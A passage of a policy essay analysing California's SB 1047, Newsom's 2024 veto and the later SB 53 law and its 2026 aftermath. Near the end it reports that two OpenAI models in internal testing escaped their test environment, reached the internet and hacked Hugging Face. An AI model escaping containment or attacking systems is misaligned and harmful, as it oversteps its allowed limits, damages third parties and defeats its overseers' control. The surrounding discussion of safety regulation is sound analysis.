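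The amended bill also still let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, for any violation before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024), in a second letter on 21 August, called this "a vector for overreach". Before that letter, when the sponsors outlined the amendments, they had argued that the bar was high because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also removed the June text's explicit references to shutting down a model or deleting its weights, although a court could still order any relief it thought appropriate. For open-weight models, an injunction would have mattered most before publication, since no court order can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

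The final bill also required yearly audits from 2026. The June text would not have required audits until 2028, but from then on a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final bill dropped the certificate, so an auditor could criticize a release but not block it. The Agency did not have to issue its audit rules until the start of 2027, so the first audits might have taken place without them.

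### Licences that disclaim liability

Open-source licences normally state that the software comes without a warranty and that its authors are not liable for any damage it causes. Ball credited such waivers with much of open-source software's success. The final bill would have voided any contract term waiving liability for violating the bill, or passing that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

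This clause concerned only liability for violating the bill, so it would not have made open-source licences illegal. A licence could still have protected a developer from, say, a claim by a user who lost money because the model gave a wrong answer. The effect on a standard disclaimer is less clear, because it covers both kinds of liability. A court might have struck it down completely or only where it conflicted with the bill. Developers could have avoided the problem by writing an exception into their licences.

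A disclaimer would have been of little use in the cases the bill was mainly about, because neither the Attorney General nor the victims of an attack on a power grid are parties to a model's licence. The clause would have mattered more for licences in which users promise to cover any claims against the developer. Without that promise, a company that gave its weights away could not have made the people who altered them pay for its liability under the bill. The clause also applied to closed developers, but they can charge their customers enough to cover the risk.

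### Who changed their position

In its second letter, to Governor Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own version and the original. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. The bill had met several of Anthropic's requests but not all.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though the Agency took over its main tasks |
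| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop rules requiring uniform prices | Yes |
| End most enforcement before harm | Partly, since injunctions remained |
| Let the state raise the computing threshold but not lower it | No, it could do either |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours |

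Anthropic's support has little bearing on Howard's main concern, because the company, which kept its own models closed, did not discuss open-weight models in either letter. In its July letter, it did address his comparison between models and general-purpose tools. It agreed that a laptop manufacturer should not be responsible if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it, but argued that AI is different because developers can in principle train a model to refuse to take part in destruction. That is a good reason to hold a developer responsible for a model it controls, but a weaker one when the weights are public, because users can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

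Ball had hoped for a compromise and thought Anthropic's July letter sensible, but the amendments did not persuade him. He granted that if AI were dangerous enough, and a large company were willing to publish a dangerous model anyway, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with the problem. He did not believe those conditions held in 2024, and he thought lawmakers should respond to known facts, not predictions. He also thought the bill imposed safety standards that did not yet exist and exposed developers of open models to "broad and nebulous" liability.

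Anthropic also thought the science was immature, but it wanted flexible rules immediately because it expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It disagreed with Ball mostly about how soon the danger would arrive and how much evidence a legislature needs before acting.

On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology quoted them as saying that it created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Four days later, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, responded to the amendments in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised the "great improvements", in particular the new requirement to publish safety information, but still opposed the bill. They argued that methods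 for testing AI safety were underdeveloped and that the bill would push developers towards closed models. They also thought the bill would not stop anyone from building a weapon, because a developer could publish the same model in another state and Californians could download it.

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the eight members in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi argued that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that leading companies had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. Gandhi added that a company could not avoid the law by moving its headquarters, since the bill would apply to any company doing business in California. This last argument is convincing about Meta but less so about foreign developers with no business in the state, and in June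 Howard had ranked two Chinese open models above Meta's best.

On open source, Gandhi pointed to the $10 million fine-tuning rule, the limits on the shutdown duty, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and open-source developers. The first two helped people who build on open models and spared original developers some duties over copies outside their control. None made it easier to publish a model that posed a serious risk. CalCompute would have needed money that the legislature had not yet appropriated.

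The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, did not change its position either. In a statement on the possible veto, it said the concerns it raised in May remained, including "undue burdens" on open-source development that would make startups more dependent on proprietary systems.

### Howard's criteria and the August text

Howard does not seem to have published an essay or given an interview about the August text, although he may have commented on social media. His criteria from April and June still show which of his objections the amendments met. The amendments removed the fees and the penalty of perjury for a false certification, and greatly reduced the threat of civil penalties where no harm had occurred.

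In his June essay, Howard wanted the law to regulate deployment but not the release of model weights. The final bill covered deployment, including within a company, but applied the same requirements to publishing the weights. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care to find safeguards for a model, although Howard thought only a system could have them.

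## Newsom's veto and the law that followed

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September despite the August amendments and gave his reasons in a short message to the State Senate.

### The governor's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to the thresholds. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power used to train a model or on "the system's actual risks", and he clearly preferred the second. But SB 1047 used both. The thresholds decided which developers had to test their models, and the risk that remained after testing and safeguards decided whether they could release them. Developers know what they spent on training, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is before testing it, so a law based on actual risk would still need some way to choose which models to test.

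Newsom also thought that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. There was already some evidence for this. In a podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), Dean Ball pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which were released in the month of the veto and improve their answers by using more computing when responding. He thought they probably fell below the bill's thresholds, although they led the benchmarks. Kimi K2.5's later performance, on a small fraction of Grok 4's computing, is further evidence. These models show that training compute is a poor guide to general ability, but they don't show that a small specialised model could cause a catastrophe.

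Newsom complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. That overstates what the bill required. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties, because the safety duties fell on the model's developer and concerned only mass casualties and comparable disasters. Newsom's test would also miss many of the people the bill was mainly meant to stop, such as someone who plans a biological attack with a chatbot at home rather than in a high-risk setting like a hospital or a power station.

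His remaining objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant that lawmakers should first study what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. The final bill was somewhat adaptable, since it would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds from 2027.

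Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also thought that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that OpenAI had urged him to leave AI regulation to the federal government. Newsom rejected that argument but still vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted.

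If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as Newsom argued, the obvious remedy is a broader law, but his worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public calls for a narrower one. Rozenshtein made much the same point and called the message "extremely puzzling". The two objections are consistent if Newsom wanted a law that covered dangerous uses of any model and left harmless uses alone. But such a law depends on identifying the dangerous uses in advance, and he did not explain how to do so.

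### Where Newsom agreed with Howard

Newsom's emphasis on deployment resembles Howard's. In his April letter, Howard asked lawmakers to regulate applications in high-risk areas, and Newsom's complaint about high-risk environments is much the same. Both also denied that harm depends on a model's size. In June, Howard gave examples of harmful models, many small and simple, and also cited Robodebt, an Australian scheme whose algorithm, in his account, wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services. These are good reasons to regulate how governments use algorithms, but Robodebt was not the kind of disaster SB 1047 addressed, and it doesn't show that a small model could cause that kind of disaster.

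Newsom and Howard differed over thresholds. Howard's proposal kept the computing threshold but applied it to the combined total for all the models in a system. It would not have covered a small specialised model used on its own, so Newsom's objection applies to Howard's proposal as well as to the bill.

Newsom did not adopt Howard's central distinction between release and deployment. He used "model" and "system" loosely, and he never mentioned open source, the release of weights, fine-tuned copies or a developer's liability for what other people do with its model. Someone could accept every reason he gave and still think the state should stop companies from publishing dangerous weights. Newsom may have worried about open-source developers, but he did not give that as a reason for the veto.

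### Reactions to the veto

Wiener objected that Newsom's criticisms contradicted one another: the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, because leading AI experts had helped to write it. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's comments while the bill could still be changed. On a plain reading, Wiener was right about the contradiction. His reply about evidence is weaker, because the experts' standing does not show how soon models will become dangerous, which is what Newsom wanted to know.

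Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, writing that open source "came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize" (Ng, 2024). Like Howard, he thought the law should regulate applications instead of the technology itself. The veto removed the threat that worried him, but Newsom's reasons for it did not mention open source, so Ng quoted only what Newsom had written about evidence.

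Other critics thought the bill threatened open models. Rozenshtein read it as effectively banning advanced ones, and Ball found it "very hard to imagine" how developers could publish much more capable models under it. Howard predicted that restricting Californian developers would make Americans who wanted full access to model weights rely more on Chinese models. Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot even though the bill failed, so their success must have had other causes.

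Even opponents of the bill disagreed about regulating uses instead of models. Ball feared separate AI rules for every trade, from dentistry to plumbing, when firms were still working out how to use AI. He preferred to rely on existing law and add a statute only where experience revealed a gap, as it had with malicious deepfakes. Rozenshtein thought regulation by use was the only realistic future. Lawyers who use AI to write a brief, for example, already have a duty to check that the cases they cite are real. Neither approach would do much to stop deliberate misuse, a limit Howard had accepted in his own proposal.

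Some of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on industry influence. Teri Olle, of the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, said the bill's failure showed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Brice reported that the industry had lobbied intensely, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* named Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi among the opponents. Newsom had told the newspaper that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was". That suggests he was open to persuasion, but it does not show who persuaded him. Supporters had pressed him too, including more than 125 entertainment industry figures who signed a letter asking him to approve the bill. Rozenshtein wondered whether Newsom's national ambitions had played a part, but admitted he had "no idea".

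### From the expert group to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor with an AI startup who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took no position on any particular bill and based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify".

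*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. The state therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions, but makes them disclose their evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. This answers Newsom's objection about evidence better than his others, because the disclosures help lawmakers decide what to do next.

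Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of this into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". To satisfy opponents, the legislature had dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

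The table below compares SB 1047's final text with the enacted law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered until 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | General-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of covered models | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
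| When a fine-tuner takes on duties | At 3×10^25 FLOP, if the cost also exceeds $10 million | No separate threshold |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but developers must publish a report |
| Shutdown | Duty covers training and copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No duty |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
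| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

### What SB 53 regulates

SB 53 selects the models it regulates by size. Newsom had criticised computing thresholds in 2024, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The law also applies regardless of whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, thought SB 53 unusual because it places duties on the companies that develop models rather than the businesses that deploy AI tools.

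The law also leaves out the small, specialised models that Newsom had warned about. It covers only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for many tasks. SB 1047 had no such condition, so it could have covered a very expensive model built only for biology. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left the matter for future legislation. It is hard to see why Newsom signed SB 53 if thresholds and high-risk uses had been his decisive objections to SB 1047. The two bills differed most in how much they required of developers.

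SB 53 also brought back the definition of an "artificial intelligence model" that Howard had criticised. His argument that the definition misses base models is even less convincing for SB 53 than it was for SB 1047. The new law's description of a foundation model closely fits a base model, and its computing threshold counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer.

The law's definition of "deploy" covers both things that Howard wanted to keep apart. A developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. Open-weight developers therefore have the same duties as closed ones. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a new model. But the developer writes the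 framework itself, and the law does not require it to show that a model is safe before publishing the weights. Howard's conclusion that large open models "can't be released at all" depended on such a requirement, so it does not apply to SB 53.

The state could still fine a developer for publishing the weights of a model with certain dangerous abilities if the developer's own framework ruled that out. The developer could avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), an earlier draft would have required a developer to explain its reasoning if it deployed a model despite a catastrophic risk, but the final law does not.

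The law defines a frontier developer partly by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which most naturally means that someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it with little computing does not become one. The law has no category like SB 1047's "covered model derivative" and does not make the original developer liable for harm done with altered copies, although people can still sue under existing law. Only large developers face its civil penalties. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have been ten times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

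In one respect, SB 53 may require more of open-weight developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required them to report incidents only for copies under their control. SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models once it discovers the incident, and does not mention control. A developer that learned of a deadly attack using a downloaded copy might have to report it, though it is unclear whether a heavily altered copy would still count as the developer's model.

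Howard does not seem to have published an essay about SB 53. The law followed neither of his main drafting suggestions, since it regulates models and treats the publication of weights as deployment. It is closer to Ball's proposal, made within days of the veto, to begin with transparency and whistleblower protection. In 2025, Ball gave the bill about a 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of September, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

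### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Singer and colleagues report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a Trump administration effort to remove rules the administration considers burdensome, through a December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy and March 2026 White House recommendations for legislation. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is also targeting California's AI laws. Moses still listed SB 53 as current law in mid-November, though the law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

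In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, but the company did. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The enacted text counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft had also counted property damage, which might have covered this attack.

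The escape is also relevant to Howard's argument that a rule on internal deployment would make separate shutdown controls for training unnecessary. These models got out of an environment meant to contain them, so such a rule would have to cover models the developer is trying to keep isolated. A way to shut those models down would also be useful.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to study mandatory independent checks, wider incident reporting and kill switches. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations were announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, limits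 on AI that designs its own successors, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In some ways they would go further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but did not give officials an emergency power to order a shutdown. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, such a power could not reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.
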